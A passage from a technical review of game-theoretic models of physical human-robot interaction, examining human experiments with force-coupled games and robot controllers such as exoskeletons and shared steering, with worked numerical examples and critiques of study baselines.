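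The robot's accumulated cost was 40.1% lower than if it responded only to the most likely policy, and 27.5% lower than if it averaged its stored responses to all five. Part of the explanation is that it worked less:

| Robot's response | Robot's effort | Person's effort | Robot's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises expected cost | 25.8 | 67.6 | 112.4 |
| Responds to the most likely policy | 182.0 | 64.9 | 187.6 |
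| Averages its stored responses | 122.0 | 62.5 | 155.1 |

The person worked 4% to 8% harder than with the alternatives, and their share of the combined effort rose from about a third or less to 72%. The combined effort was much lower, but a designer of an assistive device might still prefer a robot that does more of the work.

This comparison used a single starting state. All three robots used the estimated probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how much the estimation helps. The simulated people also came from the five policies that the robot was considering. The method can gradually discount old evidence, but the benchmark test gave all evidence equal weight, so it didn't measure how quickly the robot would notice a person changing their behaviour.

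### Finding the person's optimum without estimating the cost

If the robot's only aim is to give the person what they want, it may not need their cost function. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, consider a person who chooses $h$ and a machine that chooses $m$. Both try to minimise the same cost, which only the person knows. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same situation and has the robot learn the cost, whereas the machine in this paper searches only for the pair of actions that minimises it.

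The machine keeps a guess $(\hat h,\hat m)$ of that pair. In the version where each player controls a single number, every round of the experiment had three steps:

1. The machine holds its action at $\hat m$, and the person settles on their best response $h'$.
2. The machine follows the rule $m = \hat m + (h-\hat h)$, so that it moves whenever the person does. The person settles again, which leaves the machine at $m''$.
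3. The new guess is $(h', m'')$.

The rule in the second step gives the person some control over the machine. If the machine's action is too high, the person will move away from their own preferred action to bring the machine's down, and the machine can use this movement to determine which way to change its action.

Isa and colleagues used the cost $\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac12m^2$, measuring both actions from their optimum. Suppose the guess is $(0, 0.64)$. While the machine holds its action fixed, the person's best action is 0. When the machine follows the rule, the person minimises $\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac12(0.64+h)^2$ by choosing −0.32, which brings the machine's action to 0.32. The new guess is $(0, 0.32)$. Each further round halves the error again, so after ten rounds the error is about 0.0006.

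They tested this with 140 people recruited online, who used a mouse to keep a circle, whose radius showed the current cost, as small as possible. They placed the optimum away from the centre of the screen and randomly reversed the mouse's direction between trials, so that people couldn't rely on remembering where to go. Eighty people played the basic game, with eight different wrong starting guesses for the machine. The other 60 played versions in which one or both players controlled two numbers. In every version the machine's guesses converged towards the optimum over ten rounds, and in the basic game they closely followed the simulated guesses.

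This is good evidence that the algorithm works when people have a clear cost to minimise. Isa and colleagues point out that they supplied that cost themselves, and that the conditions for convergence are still an open question. They also screened out anyone who repeatedly failed to find the optimum in simple test trials. A tired worker or a patient might not respond as reliably.

Convergence can fail even if people respond perfectly. With the cost $\tfrac12h^2+0.35m^2-0.8hm$, which is also bowl-shaped with its minimum at zero, guesses that start at $(0,0.1)$ move away from the minimum, and after six rounds $\hat m$ is −0.67. The guesses converge if the machine moves $\hat m$ only half as far each time, but how large a step is safe depends on the cost, so it can't be determined in advance when the cost is unknown.

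The method also becomes slow as the number of actions grows, because the machine has to vary each part of its rule separately. When both players controlled two numbers, each round took five 25-second trials, so ten rounds took about 21 minutes. With six numbers each, a round would take 37 trials, and ten rounds would take more than two and a half hours.

A robot with its own objective needs to know more than the person's preferred outcome. In the table example, the algorithm could at best discover that the person wants the window. It would not show how much they would mind the wall, and the robot needs to know that to weigh their preference against the risk of covering the radiator.

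## Testing whether people behave as the game predicts

Most of these methods assume that people respond to a partner in a particular way, and many assume that the two players are in equilibrium. Dragan doubted the equilibrium assumption because equilibria are hard to compute and a game often has several. Experiments in behavioural economics also suggest that people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do.

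The effect of a few steps of reasoning depends on the game. In the self-interested load game, two steps bring the person's force from 0.5 to 0.656, close to the equilibrium force of 0.667. At the doorway, each extra step reverses the person's choice. Suppose each player starts by assuming the other will go. A person who thinks one step ahead waits. A person who thinks two steps ahead expects the robot to wait and so goes, while one who thinks three steps ahead expects it to go and so waits.

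People also depart from equilibrium when it is easy to work out. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects can cooperate with the other by staying loyal or defect by accusing them. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Braun and colleagues cite reports that players in the usual laboratory version cooperate almost half the time. They tested whether the same thing happens when people feel the penalties in their arms.

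### A prisoner's dilemma made of springs

In Braun and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect gets 3 years if both cooperate and 7 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets 10. Their experiment replaced the years with the stiffness of a virtual spring that resisted each player's movement. Two people sat side by side, and each used the handle of a robotic device to move a cursor forward to any point on a bar 15 centimetres wide. One edge of the bar stood for cooperation and the other for defection. The stiffness each player felt depended on both players' positions along their bars.

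Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the players' positions, from 0 at the cooperative edge to 1 at the defecting edge. Filling in the values between the four corners of the original game gives the first player a stiffness proportional to

$$3 - 3x_1 + 7x_2$$

A player who defects by moving from one edge to the other lowers their own stiffness by 3 units and raises the partner's by 7, wherever the partner is. Two self-interested players should therefore both defect. A player who also gives the partner's stiffness a cooperation weight $w$ should defect only if $w$ is below 3/7 (about 0.43).

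Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials, and the defecting edge could change sides between sets. Nobody told them the rules, and a divider hid each player's arm and cursor from the other. All eight pairs tended strongly towards the Nash outcome by the end of a set. Eight other people played alone, with a handle in each hand, and all of them preferred the cooperative outcome. Someone who holds both handles feels both springs, so moving either hand to the defecting edge raises the total stiffness they feel by 4 units, and cooperation is the easiest way to do the task.

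These results fit the game's prediction, but each player only had to notice that one side of the bar was easier to reach, and could treat the rest of the variation in the spring as noise. The experiment also can't show how considerate people are, because players couldn't feel or see how their choices affected their partner. Braun and colleagues suggest showing players their partner's force to test whether they would then cooperate more.

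In their other game, two players pulled a virtual mass to a target, as if with ropes. Each player saw the mass's movement along only one axis, perpendicular to the other player's. The mass moved by the sum of the two players' displacements, and springs made longer pulls harder. If both pull diagonally, each moves only 71% as far as when each pulls along their own axis, and stores half as much energy in the spring. But a self-interested player gains nothing from pulling along the other player's axis, so at the Nash equilibrium each pulls straight along their own.

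On average, each player in a pair pulled close to their own axis, and people using both hands pulled close to the diagonal. Results varied considerably between pairs and between individuals, perhaps because the task was harder to learn. (The methods section lists eight pairs and eight single players for this game, but a figure legend lists four of each.) The partner affects the length of a player's best pull but not its direction, so here too people could find the equilibrium direction without predicting what their partner would do.

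### Games with several equilibria

When the better side depends on where the partner goes, a player needs more than a fixed habit. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2011), in *Motor coordination*, used the same kind of force task to test four such games. In "choosing sides", two people have to make matching choices, as when they meet in a corridor. "Chicken" resembles the doorway example, and "battle of the sexes" resembles the disagreement about where to put the table. In the "stag hunt", two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a smaller animal alone. In all four games, both players had to end up at the same equilibrium to succeed.

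*Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* counts this study among several in which pairs converged to Nash equilibria without a verbal description of the game. The players felt the resistance change as they moved, so they could correct a poor choice mid-movement. Two people who both drift towards the easier side can coordinate this way without first working out the equilibria. A person at a real doorway may get no such signal until both parties have committed.

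Turnwald, Althoff and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Human Avoidance Behavior*, recorded people walking past each other and modelled their choice of path as a game. They tested games with simultaneous and sequential choices, using several cost functions from earlier work. The game models reproduced people's decisions more accurately than a model that predicts each person separately and then plans around the prediction. This supports including mutual avoidance in a robot's model of pedestrians. It is weaker evidence that people play an equilibrium, because people who follow a simple rule for giving way also avoid each other, and the separate-prediction model doesn't include such rules.

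### When better actions are only more likely

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, both players choose actions according to the exponential rule that robots use to infer costs, with $\beta$ representing rationality. Each player calculates the expected cost of an action from the actual probabilities of the other's actions. As $\beta$ grows, the players make fewer mistakes and their behavior approaches a Nash equilibrium.

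The two ideas make different predictions when the loss from a mistake changes. In the spring game, defecting saves a player 3 units. With $\beta = 0.5$, the player defects with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) = 0.82$. If defecting saved only 1 unit, the probability would be 0.62, and if it saved 5 it would be 0.92. At the Nash equilibrium, the player defects with probability 1 in all three cases.

*Bounded rational response equilibria* reports an experiment based on this difference. Pairs played three versions of the spring game with the same Nash equilibrium. The degrees of freedom in the statistics imply that there were eight pairs. One player faced the same forces in every version, while the other's loss from moving away from the equilibrium varied. The second player defected more often when that loss was larger and less often when it was smaller ($p<0.001$). The first player's behaviour did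 not change significantly. Both results match the quantal response equilibrium, and the change in the second player's behaviour contradicts the Nash prediction that both players would behave the same way in all three versions.

The player with changing costs stopped right at the defecting edge less often than the basic model predicted. The fit improved when the researchers added each player's starting tendencies to the model, which they measured from the first trial of every set. People in that role began mostly near the middle of the bar and moved only part of the way from there towards the best action. A robot's predictions about someone it has just met should likewise allow for that person's habits.

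The experiment also suggests how people reached these outcomes. At the start of a set, both players were equally likely to defect or cooperate, and over about the next ten trials they came to favour defecting. They rarely moved far along the bar within a single reach, so most of the learning took place between trials. A simulated pair produced the same pattern with *Q-learning*, in which each player keeps a running estimate of each action's cost and chooses lower-cost actions more often, without any model of its partner.

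In an earlier paper, *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs*, the same group (Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun, 2021) compared learning methods in a wider set of games. These included two versions of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The equilibrium there requires both players to randomise. When the researchers reduced each movement to a choice between two sides, several learning methods fitted the data equally well. When they used the exact positions, a form of Q-learning with an extra penalty for departing from one's average behaviour fitted best. Randomised play is therefore also weak evidence that people reason about each other.

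### What partners can sense of each other

People carrying a table together can feel each other's forces and usually see each other. Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019), in *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, varied how much information partners had about each other. A virtual spring connected the hands of two people who could not see or hear each other. Both moved from the same start to the same target, 10 centimetres away, but each had to pass through a different point on the way. One player's point was near the start and slightly below the direct line, and the other's was near the target and slightly above it. Each player saw only their own point, and their score depended on passing close to it and keeping the force in the spring low.

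Fifteen pairs took part, five in each of three groups. The first group could only feel the force, the second also saw it as an arrow on the screen, and the third felt the force and saw the partner's cursor. Each pair made 120 movements with the spring switched on, apart from occasional trials without it.

Chackochan and Sanguineti compared the pairs' movements with the predictions of a differential game. The model treats the hands as two masses joined by a spring. Each player's cost is the sum of terms for the distance from their own point, the force in the spring, their effort, and any failure to stop at the target. At the Nash equilibrium, the two hands follow nearly the same path through both points.

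The alternative is a *no-partner* strategy, in which each player chooses a rule as if nobody else were acting. The rule may still respond to where the load or the spring is. In the game where a person and a robot return a drifting load to its mark, with one step left, the person would push with $-0.67x$ and the robot with $-0.50x$. Each push would make sense if the other player did nothing, but together they send the load past the mark to $-0.17x$. The person's cost is $0.50x^2$, compared with $0.375x^2$ at equilibrium, and the robot's is $0.28x^2$, compared with $0.125x^2$.

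In the task with the spring, no-partner players would take turns leading. Each would steer through their own point, then let the partner drag them towards the other one. Chackochan and Sanguineti measured this with a *leadership index*, the average power of the spring's force on a player's hand during the 300 milliseconds before the crossing. The index is negative when the player moves against the spring, and so leads, and positive when the spring pulls the player along.

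All three groups learned to pass closer to the partner's point, and those who could see the partner's cursor learned faster and got closer. By the end, their movements resembled the Nash equilibrium, while pairs who could only feel the force still took turns leading at the later point ($p=0.01$ for the difference between these groups). The same trend at the earlier point was not significant. Each group had only five pairs, so Chackochan and Sanguineti advise caution about generalising. They also adjusted some of the model's parameters to match the force-only group, so its fit to that group is not an independent test.

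They explain the learning with *fictitious play*, in which each player responds optimally to what the partner has done before. Their simplified version uses only the latest trial. In simulation, players with good information approached the Nash equilibrium, and players with poor information kept the leader and follower roles. A player using fictitious play must predict the partner's actions but doesn't need to know the reasons for them. This fits the fact that people gave no consistent answer when the experimenters asked them afterwards what their partner had been trying to do.

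If people can barely sense what a robot is doing, its designer should expect them to plan without accounting for the robot and correct their movements afterwards. Displaying the robot's movements could make the equilibrium model more accurate and the task easier.

### How coordination develops over trials

De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues (2024), in *Computational joint action*, turned this account of learning into a model that they could fit to individual people. After trial $t$, a player has a prediction $\hat u_t$ of the partner's action and a noisy observation $y_t$ of what the partner did. The next prediction combines them:

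$$\hat u_{t+1} = A\big[\hat u_t + K_t\,(y_t - \hat u_t)\big]$$

Here $K_t$ sets how far the player corrects the prediction, and $A$ sets how much of the corrected prediction they carry over to the next trial. A player relies more on the observation if they can sense the partner clearly or think the partner's behaviour changes a lot. They then choose an action at random, favouring those with a lower expected cost. Players usually choose more consistently as trials go on, which the model represents as a rise in $\beta$.

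De Vicariis and colleagues first simulated the stag hunt without human participants. The simulated pairs reliably settled on the stag only when the players could observe each other clearly and believed their partner was predictable. When they believed their partner was erratic, they hunted rabbits, the safer choice. When they believed their partner was predictable but could not observe each other well, they switched between the two equilibria.

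Next, they fitted the model to the 15 pairs from the earlier experiment. On average, it accounted for 86% of the variation in people's movements. Of the fitted parameters, only the noise in sensing the partner differed significantly between the groups, and it was lowest in the group that could see the partner's cursor. Using only the movements, the fitting procedure thus recovered the difference the experimenters had created.

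That game had two equilibria, one for each order of passing the points, but one required a much shorter path, and everyone chose it. In a new experiment, De Vicariis and colleagues placed the points so that both orders were equally good. Thirty-six people took part in 18 pairs. Half could only feel the force, and the rest also saw it displayed.

Coordination was now much less common. De Vicariis and colleagues counted a player as having learned if, by the end, they passed within 2 centimetres of their partner's point on average. Seven of the 18 players in the force-only group and nine of the 18 in the other group met this criterion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs settled on an order, while in others the partners ignored each other or kept switching between opposite orders, like two people stepping from side to side in a corridor.

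The fitted model estimated less sensory noise for the learners than for the others, even though everyone in a group had the same display. The noise parameter may therefore reflect how much attention people paid to their partner as well as how well they could sense the partner's actions. Learners also seemed to expect a less predictable partner. This is the opposite of what the stag hunt simulation suggests, so the conditions that help pairs coordinate in one game may not help in another.

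The experiment supports the original objection's point about multiple equilibria. When one equilibrium was clearly easier, pairs found it without talking, but when two were equally good, more than half the players did not learn to coordinate. If a robot faces two equally good equilibria, showing its choice early, as at the doorway, would probably help more than calculating them more accurately.

### Counting the partner's cost

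The experiments with springs provide little evidence about whether people care what happens to a partner. Sullivan, Buggeln and colleagues (2026), in *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, tested whether people care by using a task in which they could see their partner's goal and could help at some disadvantage to themselves.

Two people each moved a handle, and a cursor stayed at the midpoint between their hands. Each had to bring the shared cursor into their own target, 25 centimetres ahead, and hold it there. Each target was either 1.05 or 20 centimetres wide, and both people could see both targets. A person with a narrow target had to correct any sideways error, but a person with a wide one could ignore it. The experimenters explained that each person's success depended only on their own target, so someone with a wide target had nothing to gain by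 correcting an error for a partner with a narrow one.

On some trials, the cursor jumped 3 centimetres sideways partway through the movement. Sullivan and colleagues measured people's reactions on separate probe trials, in which an invisible wall let the handles move only forwards and the cursor jumped back after about a quarter of a second. They recorded how hard people pushed sideways against the wall between 180 and 230 milliseconds after the first jump. Earlier research had found that responses in this window are involuntary, so people were probably not choosing to be polite.

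The model is a linear-quadratic game of the kind that coupled Riccati equations can solve. The state includes the positions and velocities of both hands, the cursor and the targets. Each player pays for the cursor's distance from their own target and for their own effort, and sees everything with a delay of 110 milliseconds. Sullivan and colleagues then add the partner's cost with a weight, exactly as $w$ does here, and compare four hypotheses:

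- People plan as if the partner did nothing, and count only their own cost.
- People take the partner's feedback rule into account, but count only their own cost.
- People take the partner's rule into account and count both costs equally ($w=1$).
- People take the partner's rule into account and count the partner's cost at half the weight of their own ($w=0.5$).

A one-step version shows why these lead to different reactions. Suppose the cursor is off by $x$, the players push with $h$ and $r$, and the remaining error is $x' = x+h+r$. Let $q_H$ and $q_R$ be the weights that the player and the partner put on their own error, with 0 for a wide target and the same large number for a narrow one. The player's best push is then $-(q_H + w\,q_R)\,x'$, and the partner's is $-(q_R + w\,q_H)\,x'$. Together they remove nearly all of the error, and the player's share of the correction is

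$$\frac{q_H + w\,q_R}{(1+w)(q_H+q_R)}$$

If the player instead plans as if the partner did nothing, they try to remove the whole error themselves whenever their own target is narrow. The predicted shares are:

| Hypothesis | Both targets wide | Only partner's narrow | Only own narrow | Both narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores partner, own cost only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anticipates partner, own cost only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
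| Anticipates partner, equal costs | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Anticipates partner, $w = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The full model predicts the same ordering. Two comparisons distinguish the hypotheses. If people push harder when only the partner's target is narrow than when both are wide, they are taking the partner's cost into account. If they push less when both targets are narrow than when only their own is, they are relying on the partner to provide some of the effort, and they put more weight on their own cost than on the partner's.

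Sullivan and colleagues ran the experiment with 24 pairs. People with a wide target pushed harder when their partner's was narrow ($p<0.001$), and the effect size corresponds to 43 of the 48 participants. People with a narrow target pushed less when their partner's was also narrow than when it was wide ($p=0.002$), although this held for only about 30 of the 48. Both results matched the hypothesis with $w=0.5$, as did people's paths on trials where they could move freely.

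Another 24 pairs did the task with the targets jumping instead of the cursor. People again helped a partner with a narrow target ($p<0.001$). But their involuntary responses did not differ significantly between trials where only they had a narrow target and trials where both partners did ($p=0.274$), and the effect size was exactly what chance would give. This difference appeared from 230 milliseconds onwards. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that people may take longer to respond to a moving target than to a moving cursor, but note that earlier studies disagree.

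The evidence that people count their partner's cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that they anticipate their partner's response, at least in the involuntary window. A rule of correcting strongly for one's own narrow target and moderately for the partner's would explain the involuntary responses in the second group of pairs, but not why people in the first group pushed less when both targets were narrow. The experiments also do not establish that $w$ is 0.5, because Sullivan and colleagues did not estimate it from the data. They chose that value in advance to represent anything between self-interest and equal concern.

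### Reaching an equilibrium without working it out

People probably can't compute equilibria, but this weakens the model less than it seems to. In these experiments, people could get close to an equilibrium without solving the game, or even knowing there was one, by noticing which movements were easier, adjusting to their partner's last action, or correcting as they went.

Someone who had worked out the equilibrium by reasoning could respond to a new cost function on the first trial if they knew what it was, while someone who learns from experience will keep their old behaviour at first and then adjust. In the spring games, people had no description of the costs, so even a perfect reasoner would have had to explore at first. To separate reasoning from learning, an experimenter would have to tell people about a change in the partner's costs and look at the next trial.

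A designer can therefore use an equilibrium to forecast how people will behave after practising with a partner whose behaviour is steady. It is a poor forecast for a single encounter or for the first few trials after a software update changes how the robot responds, and a learning model suits those cases better. When mistakes barely reduce a player's payoff, the quantal response equilibrium is a better forecast than the Nash equilibrium.

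### From two people to a person and a robot

Pairs of people have advantages that a person and a robot may lack. Their arms have similar delays and strength, they adapt at similar speeds, and each can guess the other's effort from their own experience. A robot can react almost instantly or not adapt at all. The speed at which it adapts can by itself move people from one solution to another, as Chasnov and colleagues found with their computer program.

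Some evidence suggests that people treat machines as partners in a game. Chackochan and Sanguineti cite a movement game in which people playing with a computer adjusted to how cooperative its play was. As with Soni and Fox's pedestrians, though, to show that a person is playing a game with a robot, researchers must change the robot's policy and check that the person's policy changes in the predicted direction.

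Experiments also need to measure separately how much weight people give a robot's cost. Sullivan and colleagues' task would suit this if a robot replaced one partner and only the robot had a narrow target. People might help the robot as they help each other, or they might see no reason to spend effort on a machine.

A wrong guess about the person's weight could make the robot fail. Suppose the robot's target is narrow, the person's is wide, and the robot assumes that the person has a weight of 0.5. In the one-step model, the robot corrects two-thirds of a 3-centimetre error and leaves the rest to the person. If the person's weight for a robot is actually 0, the cursor stops 1 centimetre from the centre of the robot's target, which extends only about half a centimetre to each side. A robot with time for another correction could recover, but only if it detected that the person was not helping.

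## Testing whether the robot does better with the model

Even if people behave as a game predicts, a robot that uses the game may not be more useful to them. To find out, researchers have to compare it with another robot, and the result can depend on which one they choose.

The game in which a person and a robot return a drifting load to its mark shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one step is left, the load is at 1, and the person always gives the best response to the robot's push. The rows below differ only in how the robot chooses that push.

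| Robot | Robot's push | Load stops at | Person's cost | Robot's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Expects the person to push as they do alone | −0.17 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Plans as if nobody else will push | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Minimises the total and expects the person to do so too | −0.43 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
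| Plays the Nash equilibrium | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Leads | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

The Nash robot lowers the person's cost by 44% compared with a robot that does nothing. But every other active robot in the table lowers it too, and the one that ignores the person lowers it by 75%. A trial that compares a game-based robot only with no assistance therefore can't show that the game is the reason the robot helps.

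### Inferring the person's control law from the motion

Much of the work on physical contact builds on a controller that Li, Carboni and colleagues published in 2019. Drnach and Ting, in *Ask this robot for a helping hand*, describe the task they used. A person holds a handle at the end of a robot arm and moves it to a known target. The state is the error, meaning how far the hand is from the target and how fast it is moving. The robot doesn't know the person's *control law*, the rule that turns this error into a force, so it estimates the rule during the movement:

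1. The robot predicts how the handle would move under its own motor input alone.
2. It compares this prediction with the actual movement and attributes the difference to the person. Li explains this step in ASME's *Game Theory Helps Robot Design*.
3. It relates the person's input to the error at the time, which gives an estimate of their control law.
4. It updates its own control law in response, and repeats the process.

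In the load game, suppose the robot pushes with −0.25 and expects the load to stop at 0.75. The load stops at 0.25, so the robot infers that the person pushed with −0.50, which is half the distance to the mark. If the person always removes half the distance, the robot's best response is to keep pushing with −0.25, so the two are at the Nash equilibrium. If the person tires and removes only a fifth of the distance, the robot's best response is −0.40. If the person adjusts as well, the forces approach the equilibrium as they do in iterated best response.

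The method needs an accurate model of the robot and the load. If the handle catches on something, the robot will attribute the resistance to the person and respond to a control law the person is not using.

Li and colleagues tested the controller in simulation and with healthy people. According to Drnach and Ting, the simulated robot coped with a person whose strategy changed slowly, as in recovery, and with one whose strategy varied a lot, as it might after an injury. In the human experiments, the robot helped more when the person was too weak to finish the movement, then switched to resisting them as they improved, without being reprogrammed. Switching to resistance is useful in rehabilitation because, as ASME reports, some patients stop trying when a robot only assists.

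These trials are good evidence that the controller can recognise a change in the person and respond to it. They provide less evidence about whether it helps more than a simpler controller would. Wilson, in *Imperial experts create robot helper to understand and respond to human movement*, mentions two usual designs: a robot that copies or amplifies the person's movement, and one that does not take the person into account. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* credits Li and colleagues with showing that their controller was better than "independent control", which resembles the second design. It also says that earlier studies of this type only tested whether the algorithms worked. Etienne Burdet co-wrote that paper and also worked on the 2019 controller.

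### Following a target with the wrist

*Model predictive game control* (February 2026) studies people's behaviour in more detail. Participants wore a wrist exoskeleton, a motorised device that moves with the joint, with a one-kilogram load attached. They bent the wrist up and down to make a disk on a screen follow a path that looked random. They could see the next 1.5 seconds of the path, and the robot planned over the same period.

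The model gives the person a cost function with terms for position error, velocity error and effort. Effort has a weight of 1, and the robot estimates the other two weights. The robot's cost function has fixed weights on the same two errors, a weight of $1.5-\lambda$ on its own effort and a weight of $0.5+\lambda$ on the person's. The designer sets the assistance level $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

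Counting the person's effort would make no difference in a one-step Nash game, because the robot takes the person's push as given. It does matter over several steps if the players use feedback. A smaller error now means the person will push less later, so the robot has a reason to remove more of the error itself. The controller can account for this because it computes the feedback equilibrium, using coupled Riccati equations.

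The program estimates the person's weights from the last quarter of a second of data. It calculates the person's torque, or turning force, from the motion of the wrist. It tries a pair of weights, solves the game with them and compares the predicted torque with the measured one. To finish within 10 milliseconds, the program starts from its previous estimate and tries at most six pairs in each update. It then solves the game for the next 1.5 seconds and applies the first torque, which it limits to 2 newton-metres for safety.

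In the first experiment, ten people each did two trials, and in each trial they followed the target for a minute and relaxed for a minute. The estimated weight on position error rose to a steady level within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped quickly when they relaxed ($p<0.001$). The weight on velocity error did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The position weight therefore shows whether someone is taking part, although full participation is easy to distinguish from none.

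In the second experiment, 20 participants each alternated between five two-minute trials with assistance, at $\lambda=0.5$, and five one-minute trials without it. With assistance, they applied less torque, used their muscles less and followed the target more accurately ($p<0.001$ for each).

Comparing the robot's help with no assistance is a weak test of the model, because the robot could help just by holding up its own weight and the load. Together these have a mass of 1.2 kilograms, centred 9 centimetres from the joint, so holding them level takes about 1.06 newton-metres. A motor that only cancelled this weight, without a model of the person, would also have reduced people's effort and might have made them more accurate.

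The researchers also examined whether each person settled into a stable way of working with the robot. They call this state an *apparent Nash equilibrium* because it is an equilibrium according to the model's description of the person. They measured the position weight during periods when the estimate stayed nearly level for at least ten seconds. About 74% of the variation in this weight was between people, and 26% was within the same person.

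This is good evidence that people differ and that each person is fairly consistent. It doesn't show that they are in equilibrium, because someone who followed a fixed habit and never considered the robot would also produce a steady estimate. The model's predictions of torque were off by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, mostly because they were too low. That is more than a quarter of the torque needed to hold the robot and load level.

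People learned something about the robot, as the correlation between their torque and the robot's increased from the first assisted trial to the last ($p<0.01$). Despite the better coordination, their accuracy did not change significantly.

In the third experiment, the same 20 people worked with the robot at four values of $\lambda$, in random order. At higher values, the robot did more and the person did less, while position errors stayed about the same. The correlation between the torques was highest at 0.5 and 0.7. People with a higher position weight than others at one value of $\lambda$ tended to have a higher one at the other values too, except at $\lambda=1$, where the robot took over.

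People clearly responded to the change in the robot's policy. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that people act in a game-theoretic way, but a person who only corrects the errors they see would also do less when the robot does more. Another reason for caution is that the estimated position weight fell as $\lambda$ rose, although the difference between 0 and 0.5 was not significant. If people had fixed cost functions and played the Nash equilibrium, their torque would change with $\lambda$ but their weights would not. Either people cared less about errors when the robot helped more, or the model is wrong about how they respond.

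Raising $\lambda$ also reduces the weight on the robot's own effort while increasing the weight on the person's. The first change makes the robot push harder even if it gives the person's effort no weight. To find out whether counting the person's effort matters, the researchers would have to change one weight at a time.

### Cooperative, non-cooperative and single-agent control

Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory*, use a more informative baseline for physical human-robot interaction (pHRI). They compare two game-based controllers with a *linear-quadratic regulator*, which computes the robot's control law as if the robot were the only player. This corresponds to the robot in the load game that plans as if nobody else will push.

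In the experiment, a person and a robot arm moved the arm's tip along a line. The person's target was at 60 centimetres and the robot's at 30. The non-cooperative controller used the Nash equilibrium. The cooperative controller minimised a shared cost, with weight $\alpha$ on the person's cost and $1-\alpha$ on the robot's. It also replaced the two targets with a single compromise target. If the two costs penalise errors equally, this target is at 45 centimetres when $\alpha=0.5$ and at 57 when $\alpha=0.9$.

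In simulation, both players stopped pushing once they reached the compromise. With the other two controllers, they kept pushing against each other even after the arm stopped moving, like the self-interested players in the load example. The person's cost was lower under cooperation only when $\alpha$ was above about 0.6, because at lower values the compromise was too close to the robot's target.

A trained person then tried all three controllers with a real arm. The cooperative controller gave the smoothest movement, and its model predicted the person's forces best. However, the participant understood all three methods and knew the value of $\alpha$. They aimed for the compromise with the cooperative controller and for their own target with the other two. Two players who aim for the same place will push against each other less whatever controller the robot uses, so the trial can't separate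 the effect of the controller from the effect of aiming for the same place.

Franceschi and colleagues also show that, in a linear task, their cooperative controller acts like a spring and a damper pulling the robot towards the shared target. The game determines the spring's stiffness and the strength of the damping. A designer could instead choose these two settings by trial and error, so a well-tuned ordinary spring-and-damper controller would be a fair baseline.

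### Handing over the lead

In *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi change $\alpha$ during the task to decide who leads. Fuzzy-logic rules, which work with degrees of "near" and "far", calculate $\alpha$ from how close the arm is to an awkward posture, an obstacle, the limit of its reach and the target. When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the robot uses the cooperative game and helps the person go where they are pushing. When $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the robot uses the non-cooperative game and pulls back towards its own planned path.

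Five people tried this controller and two standard ones. Under *manual guidance*, the robot follows the person's push. Under *impedance control*, a virtual spring pulls it back towards its planned path.

| Situation | Manual guidance | Impedance control | Switching controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robot knows about an obstacle | Collides | Almost always avoids it | Almost always avoids it |
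| Only the person knows about an obstacle | Avoids it, but can overreach | Avoids it, with some overreach | Avoids it, with the least overreach |
| Only the person knows about an extra stop | Reaches it | Does not reach it | Reaches it |

Under manual guidance, two people stretched the arm so far that it made an emergency stop, and the researchers replaced those two trials with new ones.

The switching controller was the only one that worked in all three situations. But a robot that can't push back was bound to hit an obstacle the person didn't know about, and a robot that always returns to its own path was bound to have trouble with an extra stop. The paper describes the new controller as close to manual guidance when there is no danger and close to impedance control when there is. It doesn't compare this controller with a robot that uses the same rules to switch between the two standard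 controllers. If that robot did equally well, the rules would explain the gain and the game would be unnecessary. In an earlier experiment that Franceschi and colleagues review, a person and a robot carried a load better when their roles changed than when the roles were fixed.

The stiffness of the virtual spring also matters. It was 200 newtons per metre, so someone had to push with 20 newtons to hold the arm 10 centimetres from its path. A softer spring would have made the extra stop easier to reach, but it would have done less to keep people away from the hidden obstacle.

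The researchers told participants that the robot might take over and asked them to let it lead if they felt this happening. The trial therefore tests whether people can recognise and accept a change of leader, but not what happens when they disagree with it.

### Sharing a steering wheel

*Guiding Co-Adaptation in Physically interacting Human-Robot Teams* (Flipse, 2021) extended the 2019 approach to a steering wheel that a person and a robot turn together to follow a moving target. The robot estimates the person's control law from the wheel's motion, without a force sensor, and uses a Nash equilibrium to choose its torque. Flipse compared two ways of adapting the robot's cost function. One made the robot do less when the person did more, and the other made it copy the person by doing more as well.

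The load game shows how these strategies differ. Suppose the complementary robot chooses its weight on the load's position so that its weight and the person's always add up to 3, while the copying robot uses the same weight as the person. At the Nash equilibrium, the load stops at 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of the two weights:

| Person's weight | Complementary robot's weight | Load stops at | Copying robot's weight | Load stops at |
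|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.13 |

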